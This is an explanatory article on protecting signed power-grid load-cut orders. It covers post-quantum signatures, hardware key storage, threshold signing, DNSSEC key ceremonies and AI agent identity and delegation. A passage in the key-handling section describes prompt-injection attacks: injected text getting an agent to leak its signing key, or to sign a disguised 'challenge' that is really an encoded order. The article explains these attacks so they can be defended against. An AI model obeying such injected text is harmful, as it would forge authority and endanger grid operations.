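In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a quantum algorithm that solves this problem efficiently. Cloudflare's *NIST’s pleasant post-quantum surprise* (2022) explains that the algorithm breaks all widely used signature schemes. For elliptic curves, it uses the function f(x, y) = xB + yA. Because A = aB, adding a to x and subtracting 1 from y leaves the result unchanged. The function therefore repeats at a regular spacing, which reveals a. A quantum computer can evaluate the function on a superposition of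 many pairs (x, y) and then extract the spacing with a Fourier transform. RSA, an older scheme, has a similar repeating pattern that reveals the factors of a large number.

The attacker needs only the regulator's public key, which is in its certificate. After calculating a, the attacker can sign a new load-cut order with any figure, recipient and date, and the gate will accept the signature. Storing the private key safely does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to steal it.

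No existing machine can do this. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number that a quantum computer had factored "without cheating" was 15. But estimates of how large a machine is needed have fallen quickly. Researchers thought breaking RSA with 2,048-bit keys would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, until Craig Gidney showed in 2025 that fewer than a million would be enough. According to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026), the company Oratomic estimated in 2026 that a different type of quantum computer could break P-256, a curve about as strong as Ed25519's, with roughly 10,000 qubits.

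Attackers can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have such a machine. But forging a load-cut order that expired in 2026 would not make any site obey it, so the danger for signatures is to keys that sites will still trust when the machine exists, such as a root key installed today for fifteen years. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this "trust now, exploit later", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. Old orders would also lose value as evidence, because a court could not tell from the signature alone whether someone had forged an order later and backdated it.

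### The announcements of November and December 2026

ML-DSA uses structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern keeps the keys small but could also help an attacker. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by one of its internal models, that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows much more slowly with problem size than it does with earlier methods.

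At the sizes in NIST's standards, however, the new method is slower than previously known attacks, which are themselves impractical. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped assess the result, said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest version of ML-DSA. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic still considers ML-DSA one of the strongest algorithms available but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

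The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) reports that NIST's October plan discourages RSA and the elliptic-curve schemes, including Ed25519, after 2030 and disallows them under its standards after 2035. On 3 December, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its standards. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that the agency will retire the older schemes sooner than planned but has set no new dates. The most important US federal systems must have quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

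In a separate warning on 2 December, the NSA said that AI companies had told the government of "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* compares the two statements, neither of which identifies the systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that it had been briefed but could not yet give all the details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

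The lattice result is no reason to avoid ML-DSA, and it does not affect Ed25519 or SLH-DSA. The NSA's warning is harder to apply because the public statements don't show which of two possibilities is closer to the truth. A weakness in an encryption method might not affect signatures, but a fast attack on elliptic curves would let someone forge the load-cut order without a quantum computer.

Confidence in a scheme can also fall quickly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. For the smallest version, the attack reduced the estimated number of steps needed to find a private key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model took around 60 hours to develop and check the attack, which does not extend to the other candidates.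 The regulator would be wise not to rely on a single scheme, and to make sure it can replace one quickly.

### Two signatures on one order

One way to do this is to sign the load-cut order with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA and have every site demand both signatures, so that a forger has to break both schemes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reported that the panel of cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's result encouraged combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Once a large quantum computer exists, though, the Ed25519 signature will add no protection. Pairing ML-DSA with SLH-DSA would still leave one sound signature if someone broke the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA, but the pair would take up about 11 kilobytes per order.

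A site that accepts either signature is only as safe as the weaker scheme. If Ed25519 is broken, an attacker can forge an order that carries only an Ed25519 signature. Listing both algorithms inside the signed order does not help, because the forger writes the whole order, including the list. The site must therefore read the requirement for two signatures from its own files.

The change takes three stages. The regulator first gets an ML-DSA key and signs every order with both keys, while older sites go on checking only Ed25519. Each site then updates its software and, for a trial period, logs failures of the new check without acting on them, because once the site requires both signatures, a bug in either check would make it refuse genuine orders. After the trial, the site starts to require both; until then, a forger who breaks Ed25519 can still get it to accept forged orders. When every site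 has switched, the regulator can stop using Ed25519 and the sites can delete the old key.

The certificates need the same upgrade. If a site still accepts certificates that the registry signs with Ed25519 alone, a forger who breaks Ed25519 can create an ML-DSA key and certify it as the regulator's. Root keys may be the hardest to replace, because manufacturers sometimes build them into hardware. The NSA advises buyers to give these root keys priority, since they may be impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A data centre that buys a gate in 2026 should therefore make sure that the gate can already check ML-DSA signatures and accept a new root key.

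## Keeping, sharing and replacing the signing keys

Every check at the gate relies on the regulator being the only one who can use its private key. But the regulator must also be able to use the key at short notice, because the load-cut order allows ten minutes. A vault that takes a day to open would protect the key, but the regulator couldn't use it in time for that evening's order.

### From generation to destruction

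A private key is a very large random number, and a poor source of randomness can make it guessable. From 2006 to 2008, because of a faulty change to the Debian operating system, its software could generate only about 33,000 different keys of each common type and size, so an attacker could try them all. The regulator should generate its key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs messages internally and never releases the private key in readable form. An intruder who takes over a server connected to the HSM can request signatures, but cannot copy the key and keep signing after staff cut the connection.

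If the regulator keeps its key in only one device, it loses the key when that device breaks. It therefore needs backups, but a thief could steal those too. IANA, part of the non-profit organisation ICANN, which coordinates domain names, has the same problem with the key at the top of the internet's domain name system. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows the key to leave its HSM only in encrypted form, for backup or transfer to another secure site. Staff carry the copies in sealed, tamper-evident bags. If they lose track of a copy on the way, they must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service.

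A thief can also use an old private key for as long as any machine trusts it. IANA keeps a replaced private key for 30 days, then destroys it at each site's next key ceremony, and is not allowed to archive it. Anyone can still check old signatures with the public key.

### The agent's own key

Agents need their own keys. The grid operator's agent might sign the exact cut for each site, and the data centre's agent might sign its requests so that the gate can identify which agent sent them. Each agent's key should be kept in the runtime, the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, or in an HSM that the runtime can use.

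The agent's signing key should never be in the model's context. Injected text could cause the model to repeat the key in an email or a web request. Software also copies the context into logs, memory files and often the model provider's servers, and anyone who found the key there could sign as the agent. Putting the key in the context has no benefit anyway, since the model can't do the signing arithmetic reliably.

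When the runtime holds the key, the model can only ask for a signature, but an attacker can exploit that too. Suppose a message tells the grid operator's agent to prove its identity to a new partner by signing a "challenge", a string of random-looking characters. Many systems use such challenges for logging in, but this string is a complete, encoded load-cut order. If the signing tool decodes the string and signs the result, the attacker has a genuine signature on an order that nobody approved. An HSM doesn't prevent this, because it signs whatever the runtime sends it.

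The signing tool should therefore refuse to sign arbitrary bytes. It should take named fields from the model, build the message itself, add the label that states its purpose, and check it against limits the grid operator has set, such as the largest cut per site and the number of orders per day. It could also require the regulator's signed authorization, and a person's approval for unusually large cuts. The agent should have separate keys for logging in and for orders, so that a site would reject an order signed with the login key.

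### Splitting a key among several holders

A single official with access to the regulator's HSM could take a bribe, or be asleep when the shortage begins. A quorum rule addresses both problems by requiring at least k of n key holders to sign before an order counts. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into n shares so that any k of them are enough to recover it, while k − 1 give no information about it.

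The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a quadratic curve, and so on. For a 3-of-5 rule, the person splitting the secret chooses a random quadratic whose value at zero is the secret. Real keys use enormous numbers, but the method also works with small ones. Take 7 as the secret and f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² as the curve, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 31. The five shares are then:

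- f(1) = 12
- f(2) = 21
- f(3) = 3
- f(4) = 20
- f(5) = 10

To recover the secret, three holders multiply each share by a weight and add the results. Holder i's weight, λᵢ, is the product of j/(j − i) over the other two holders j. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −3 and 1, which gives 3×12 − 3×21 + 1×3 = −24. Adding 31 gives 7, the secret. Two holders alone learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible value from 0 to 30, exactly one curve passes through it and their two points.

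To sign, the holders have to combine their shares on one machine, and whoever controls that machine then has the whole key.

### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature lets the holders of key shares sign together without ever reconstructing the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a method that can produce ordinary Ed25519 signatures.

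An Ed25519 public key is A = aB, and only the signer knows a. To sign an order, the signer picks a one-time secret number r, calculates R = rB, and hashes R, A and the order together to get a number c. The signature consists of R and z = r + ca. The gate checks that zB = R + cA. Because z is a sum, several holders can each calculate part of it.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, each holder i has a Shamir share aᵢ of the key. A program called the coordinator passes messages between the three who are signing:

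1. Each holder's device picks two random one-time numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the points Dᵢ = dᵢB and Eᵢ = eᵢB to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends all three holders the order and the full list of points.
3. Each holder reads the order and decides whether to sign it.
4. Each device hashes the public key, the order, the list of points and each holder's number to get a "binding factor" ρᵢ for each holder.
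5. Each device adds up Dᵢ + ρᵢEᵢ for all three holders to get R, and calculates c from R, A and the order.
6. Each device sends back zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + λᵢaᵢc.
7. The coordinator adds the three zᵢ to get z, and publishes R and z as the signature.

The one-time numbers add up to r and the weighted shares add up to a, so z = r + ca, as if one person had signed. The binding factors tie each holder's answer to one order and one set of signers. This prevents an attack that worked on some earlier schemes, in which someone who ran many signing sessions at once could combine the answers into a signature on a message that nobody had approved. The devices must never reuse their one-time numbers, because that could reveal a share. A dishonest coordinator can block a signature but cannot make one unless enough holders take part.

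The regulator could split its old key into shares and switch from one key holder to a quorum without changing anything at the sites. But the signature wouldn't show a gate who had signed, or whether there had been a quorum at all. Alternatively, each holder could sign with their own key, and the gate could count the valid signatures. This shows who approved the order and also works with ML-DSA, whereas FROST relies on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. But it makes the order longer, with three ML-DSA-65 signatures taking up almost 10 kilobytes.

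Connolly and colleagues do not prescribe a way to create the shares, but they describe one option, where a trusted dealer generates the key and splits it. The dealer briefly has the whole key and must then delete it. To avoid this, each holder can pick a random number and give every other holder a Shamir share of it. Each holder then adds up the shares received. The key is the sum of the five random numbers, but nobody calculates that sum.

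### How many holders should have to sign

Suppose the regulator gives shares to five officials. It can reach each within ten minutes with probability 0.8, and an attacker has compromised each with probability 0.05. If these events are independent, the chance of reaching at least k officials is the sum of C(5, j) × 0.8ʲ × 0.2⁵⁻ʲ for every j from k to 5, where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j officials from five. Replacing 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.05 and 0.95 gives the chance that an attacker has compromised at least k officials and can forge an order. For a 3-of-5 rule, the chance of forgery is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%.

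| Rule | Chance of reaching enough holders | Chance that an attacker can forge an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

A 3-of-5 rule is a reasonable choice here. The regulator would fail to sign in about one emergency in seventeen, compared with more than one in four under a 4-of-5 rule. A 2-of-5 rule almost always works, but makes forgery about twenty times as likely as under the 3-of-5 rule. But the regulator might do better by making its officials easier to reach. If a duty rota raised the chance of reaching each one to 0.95, a 4-of-5 rule would work 97.7% of the time, making it both more reliable and harder to forge than the original 3-of-5 rule.

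The risk also grows over time if stolen shares stay useful. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any given share in one year, the chance of having at least three shares after three years is 2.3%, as high as under a 2-of-5 rule in the first year. The holders can prevent this by refreshing their shares with a new random curve whose value at zero is zero. Adding it changes every share but leaves the key the same, and an attacker can't combine old shares with new ones.

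These figures are much too optimistic if the holders have a weakness in common. If all five use the same signing software and there is a 1% chance that an attacker has found a flaw in it, the forgery risk rises to about 1.1% under a 3-of-5 rule and 1.0% under a 4-of-5 rule. Requiring a fourth signature barely helps, because the flaw exposes every share. If three holders work for the same employer, one dishonest system administrator there could take over all three devices. A superior of all five could simply tell them to sign. A quorum protects against that person only if enough holders answer to somebody else.

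The key holders may also all be unreachable at once, because the storm that causes the power shortage might bring down the phone network. If there is a 10% chance of this, the 3-of-5 rule works only 84.8% of the time. AI agents would be especially poor key holders if they all ran on the same model, because one piece of injected text might cause all of them to sign.

### The key ceremonies of the internet's root

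The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, protects these translations with a chain of signatures that starts at the root of the system. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, hold the root's public key as their root of trust.

IANA uses the matching private key only to sign other keys. The company Verisign holds a working key for signing the root's records. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign sends IANA the public keys for the next quarter a month or two before each ceremony. At the ceremony, IANA's staff sign them in front of community representatives, outside auditors and occasional guests. IANA publishes the scripts, logs and photographs on its *DNSSEC Information* page.

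IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to reach and activate a hardware security module (HSM). An administrator and a witness open the room, and two more people open the safes. Three of seven "crypto officers" then use physical keys to open deposit boxes containing the material that activates the HSM. The officers' smartcards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the protection comes from the locks and the people. Another seven people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can recover that key.

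IANA estimates that if 5% of its trusted people are dishonest, the chance of a colluding group is less than one in a million. The 3-of-7 rule alone would give a chance of about 0.4%, so most of the protection comes from also requiring people in other roles. The calculation assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others', as in the example of the five officials. To make that assumption more realistic, IANA chooses crypto officers from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign.

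A ceremony like this is far too slow for signing the load-cut order, but the regulator could use the same two-key arrangement. A few times a year, it would hold a ceremony and use a root key to certify a working key, which any three of five duty officers could use within minutes. If someone stole the working key, the regulator could certify a new one without asking every site to install a new root key.

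### Replacing a key that millions of machines trust

Changing the root key itself is harder, because millions of machines rely on it and nobody has a complete list of them. IANA therefore publishes a new public key long before using it, in a set of keys signed with the old private key. A resolver can add the new key to those it trusts after finding it in validly signed sets for 30 days. Without this wait, a thief with the old key could immediately get resolvers to trust a new key that the thief controls. The wait gives IANA time to notice the theft, and a resolver restarts the 30-day count if it receives a validly signed set without the new key.

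ICANN planned the first replacement for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because signals from resolvers suggested that some did not have the new key. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that the signals were unreliable, partly because several resolvers can share one address. But the delay gave ICANN and Verisign time to contact operators and software developers who really had not updated. After the first change in 2018, the plan was to replace the key every three years. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies, and ICANN had to retire a key it had generated in 2023 because its HSMs were no longer supported. It moved to another manufacturer's HSMs and generated a new key in 2024.

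ICANN published that key in January 2025 and started signing with it on 11 October 2026. By then, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found a few local failures but no major outages. An administrator reported that mail servers on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware included only the old key.

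ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Some machines will probably keep it anyway. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had the 2010 key, which ICANN revoked in 2019. Domain Brief reports that ICANN will generate the next key in 2027 with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme, and phase out the current RSA scheme in 2029. A large quantum computer could break ECDSA too, so the root will need another change.

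If the key were stolen, IANA would have much less time to replace it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) calls for a temporary key within 48 hours and at least 30 days' notice before resolvers have to rely on it. Good backups are necessary even for retiring a key, because IANA needs the old private key to sign the announcement of the new one. If IANA lost the old key, resolver operators would have to install the new one by hand.

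Sites can become unreachable when a registry's old and new keys don't overlap, as happened in Albania in July 2026. Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* (2026) describes how the registry published a new key for names ending in .al and withdrew the old one while the root's records still pointed to the old key. Resolvers that checked signatures rejected every answer, so people using them couldn't reach government, bank and news sites. After three hours, Cloudflare switched off the check for .al on its own resolver. Two hours later, the registry removed its record from the root, which restored service but left the domain without signatures.

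Replacing a signing key is easier for the regulator than for ICANN because the regulator knows which sites have to obey it. Each gate can report the keys it trusts, and the regulator can wait until every gate lists the new key before switching to it.

### How misuse of a genuine key comes to light

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, including many of the Dutch government's. In July 2011, an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue at least 531 false certificates. The company kept its private keys in HSMs. According to Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, the intruder controlled all the servers that managed DigiNotar's certificates, and so could have the HSMs sign false ones without stealing the keys.

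DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it did not warn the public and missed one for Google's sites. In August, someone used that certificate to intercept connections from around 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. Most browsers accepted it, but Google's Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. A Gmail user in Iran saw Chrome's warning and reported it on a Google help forum in late August. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within a month.

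In 2023, a hacking group that the US government links to China used a Microsoft signing key to create its own login tokens. It read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it by March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a large outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's email service didn't check this and accepted the key for government accounts too. A gate that looks up which keys it trusts for each purpose, as in step 2 of the verifier's checks, would have rejected these tokens.

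The State Department noticed the theft, about a month after it began, because it paid for detailed mailbox logs and had written its own alert for unusual access. Many other customers did not have those logs. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

In both cases the signatures were valid, and people found the misuse by comparing them with something else, such as a list of expected issuers or a record of normal access. The regulator can do the same by having every gate report the unique number of each order it accepts. If a gate reports a number that isn't in the HSM's log, somebody may have a copy of the key. This check would miss an intruder like DigiNotar's, who gets the HSM itself to sign, because the order would be in the log. The regulator should also compare the orders with its officials' record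 of their decisions, and keep that record on a separate system. A public log of orders would let outsiders look for discrepancies too.

A site can watch for other signs, such as an order signed with a key that should have been retired, or an order to cut load when the grid has power to spare. Either is a good reason to phone the regulator on a number that did not come with the order, though neither proves forgery. Even after the regulator confirms a theft, the thief can keep signing orders that pass the signature check until each site learns to reject the key.

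## Identifying agents and tracing the authority they pass on

The regulator may guard its key well, but the load-cut order reaches the data centre through the grid operator's agent, which signs with its own key. The data centre can verify the agent's signature and still not know what kind of program holds the key, who runs that program, or how much of the regulator's authority it has received.

### What an agent's identity refers to

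"The grid operator's agent" could mean at least four things, and the data centre has a different use for each.

| What the identity names | In the example | What the data centre can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model and its version | Refuse agents built on a model with a known weakness |
| Running instance | The copy that started on one server at 17:52 | Block a hijacked copy and keep dealing with the others |
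| Operator | The company that runs the agent | Know whom to phone, or sue |
| Principal represented | The regulator, in whose name the order comes | Work out whether the order has authority |

A fraudster can rent the same model as the grid operator, and the grid operator might run hundreds of copies of one agent or pay a cloud company to run them. To decide whether to obey an order, the data centre mainly needs to know who operates the agent that sent it and whom that agent represents. Knowing which instance of the agent sent the order matters more after something has gone wrong.

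There is no agreement on what an agent's identity should include. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), a NIST concept paper, asks whether an agent's identity should last for a single task or stay fixed, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* treats two agents that run identical software as different identities if their owners registered them with different tools. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to the signature of the agent's current code and model, which systems would recheck at every critical operation. An agent would then lose its identity if someone tampered with it. An update by its owner would have the same effect until the owner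 registered the new version.

Many agents have no identity of their own. NIST's August post reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. The logs then show an employee's account, so nobody can tell from them whether the employee or the agent acted. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

### Identities for running software

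Engineers had to identify running programs, which they call workloads, long before AI agents existed. The most widely used standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. An organisation that uses it runs an identity server with its own signing key. Staff register each program by describing it and giving it a name, such as "grid operator, dispatch agent". When the program starts, a helper process on the same machine gets details about it from the operating system, such as the account it runs under and the hash of its software. If these details match the register, the program receives a key pair and a certificate that ties its name to the public key. In SPIRE, the standard implementation, these certificates last an hour by default and the helper keeps renewing them, so nobody has to store a password in a file.

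The certificate proves that the grid operator's identity server recognised the program as one the operator's staff had registered. The helper process does not read the text in the model's context, so an agent keeps its identity after a prompt injection. The data centre must also have the identity server's public key installed and trust the grid operator to register programs honestly.

The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is drafting ways to use such identities across several systems. In its drafts, a program sends a token containing its name and public key, and signs each request with the matching private key. Someone who copies the token in transit can't use it without that private key. The signature proves which program made the request, but not that the regulator authorised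 it.

### Signed agent descriptions

SPIFFE names are of little help to a data centre that has never dealt with the grid operator's agent. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, lets agents from different companies find and message each other. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file that lists its name, provider, address, skills and accepted login methods. The publisher can sign the card after putting it in the fixed encoding from RFC 8785.

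A valid signature proves that the key's holder published exactly this description, but not that the description is true. Anyone can sign a card for "the grid operator's dispatch agent", so the data centre has to confirm separately that the key belongs to the company. The signature can come with a web address for fetching the public key, but if the verifier accepts any address it finds there, an impostor can supply both the card and the key. Cards are also public, so presenting a genuine one doesn't prove an agent's identity. When it connects, the agent also has to show that it holds the private key of the agent described in the card.

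### Evidence from the hardware

With SPIFFE, the data centre relies on the grid operator's account of its own software, whereas hardware attestation provides evidence from a chip. The chip has a private key, and its manufacturer has certified the matching public key. As the machine starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded. The data centre sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes, so an old answer can't be replayed. If the signature is valid and the hashes match those of the software the data centre expects, it knows that this software started on a machine with a genuine chip.

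The data centre needs a trustworthy list of the expected hashes, and someone must have examined the software behind them, because a hash can match even if the software is faulty. The hashes also don't cover instructions that arrive later. Many agents call a model on another company's servers, and attestation of the agent's own machine doesn't verify that model.

In its comments to NIST, the identity company SpruceID recommended anchoring agents' identities to validated hardware and software. But in October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, so attestation is better evidence against tampering by a remote hacker than by a dishonest operator who has that access.

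### Where the standards stand

The concept paper began a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. It listed SPIFFE and several other existing standards as candidates. It focused on agents inside a single company, which can control them, and left external agents from untrusted sources for later. The load-cut order passes between organisations, so it falls largely outside the project's initial scope.

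The paper drew around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, says more respondents favoured adapting existing standards than making a bigger break with them. The NCCoE also decided to cover consumers' agents. Respondents to a separate NIST inquiry into agent security gave similar advice. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that they agreed NIST's digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

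In September, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA finalised guidance on protecting signed tokens, which covers how to guard and restrict signing keys, how long tokens should last and how to check them, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). That month, the NCCoE also outlined a demonstration in which agents help to develop and deploy software, as reported in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

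On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. Organisations should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log that it cannot alter.

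NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every tenet. It plans a practice guide with worked examples, and the NCCoE project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) As of December 2026, a data centre that wants to check a load-cut order has to combine the available standards and products itself.

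### Delegation credentials

Confirming that a message comes from the grid operator's dispatch agent doesn't establish that the agent may order a cut. That power has to come from the regulator through delegation, which means passing some of one's authority to another principal within stated limits.

South and colleagues define delegation as authenticated when an outsider can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for its actions. They propose a signed credential that identifies the agent and the person and lists the agent's permissions. The credential can also describe what the agent is unable to do. In one of their examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything in the record, but the agent reads only text and ignores a specialist's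 video assessment. If the agent had presented a signed credential stating this limitation, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, the standard behind requests such as "allow this app to see your calendar". Many services already support OAuth, so the proposal is practical to adopt. But it is designed for a human user who delegates to an agent, whereas the load-cut order starts with a public office whose staff change and passes through two organisations before it reaches the site.

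### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth has an extension called token exchange, published by the IETF in 2020 as RFC 8693, for passing authority along. Suppose the grid operator has a token that lets it request load cuts, and wants its dispatch agent to use that authority. The agent sends the grid operator's token and its own to an authorisation server. If the server's rules allow the delegation, it issues a new token that names the grid operator as the subject and the agent as the current actor. If the agent passes the task to another agent, the next token can list both agents.

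Under the standard, recipients should base access decisions on the current actor and the token's main contents, and treat earlier actors as information only. Only the server signs the new token, so the data centre can't check for itself what the regulator or the grid operator agreed to. It has to trust that the server applied the limits at every exchange. This works well inside one company. For load cuts, the regulator, the grid operator and every site would have to trust the same server or link several together, and those servers would have to stay reachable during the storm. NIST points to a newer draft, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of agents and narrow it at each step.

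In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales agent that customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts. Kovalsky reports in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that the attackers took data from more than 700 organisations, because the tokens gave far more access than any single task required. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties each token to a private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. Narrower tokens would have limited the damage even if the attackers had also stolen the keys.

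### Tokens that holders can narrow but not widen

With some tokens, an agent can pass on part of its power without asking a server. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced one kind, called macaroons, in 2014. A macaroon is a list of restrictions protected by a chain of authentication codes. Write HMAC(k, text) for the code calculated from a secret k and a text. The issuer, which alone knows the secret K, starts with an identifier and adds restrictions:

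- t₀ = HMAC(K, "token 17")
- t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "at most 40 megawatts")
- t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "only on 14 January")

The holder receives the three texts and t₂, but not t₀ or t₁. To add "only at this site", the holder calculates t₃ from t₂ and passes on t₃. To remove the date, it would need t₁, which it can't work out from t₂. It can add "at most 60 megawatts", but the limit of 40 still applies because the verifier requires every restriction to hold.

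The verifier must know K to repeat the calculation, so a site that could check the regulator's macaroons could also forge them. A data centre could still use macaroons for its own agents.

Biscuit, a newer open-source format, replaces the shared secret with signatures. The regulator signs a first block, which contains restrictions and a new public key. It then gives the grid operator the token and the matching private key. The grid operator uses that key to sign a second block with more restrictions and another new public key, then passes on both blocks but only the newest private key. The next holder can add a block but can't remove one, because that would require the earlier private key. Anyone with the regulator's public key can verify the token.

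An ordinary Biscuit block doesn't show who added it. The data centre could see that somebody had narrowed the regulator's permission to one site, but not whether it was the grid operator or a thief who had copied the token and its key. It can trace who passed the permission to whom only if each delegation names its recipient and carries the delegator's own signature.

### Checking a chain link by link

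Such delegations form a chain that the gate can check in step 7 of its procedure, where it tests whether an order is within the sender's authority. Let Sᵢ be the set of actions that link i permits, and Vᵢ the period during which it is valid. The gate accepts a request only if it meets four conditions:

1. The regulator signed link 1, and the recipient named in each link signed the next one.
2. The current time is within every Vᵢ, and no one has withdrawn any of the links.
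3. Each link is no wider than the one before: Sᵢ ⊆ Sᵢ₋₁ and Vᵢ ⊆ Vᵢ₋₁.
4. The requested action is in the last set, Sₙ.

Suppose the regulator's authority reaches the data centre's agent over three hops:

| Link | From | To | Where | Largest cut per site | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulator | Grid operator | Northern region | 40 MW | 12–18 January |
| 2 | Grid operator | Its dispatch agent | Northern region | 60 MW | 14 January |
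| 3 | Dispatch agent | Data centre's agent | This site | 60 MW | 14 January, 18:00–22:00 |

At 18:04 on 14 January, the data centre's agent asks the gate to cut 60 megawatts. All three signatures are genuine and all three links are current. The request is within link 3. Link 3 is within link 2, because the site is in the northern region, the evening is part of the day and both links have the same limit. But link 2 permits 60 megawatts and link 1 permits only 40. The grid operator signed link 2 but couldn't pass on more authority than link 1 gave it, so the gate refuses the request.

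A gate that checked the request only against the last link would have allowed the 60-megawatt cut. A gate that checked only the regulator's limit would have stopped this request but would miss other violations. For example, if the grid operator had told its agent to cut no more than 30 megawatts anywhere, that gate would still have let the agent cut 40.

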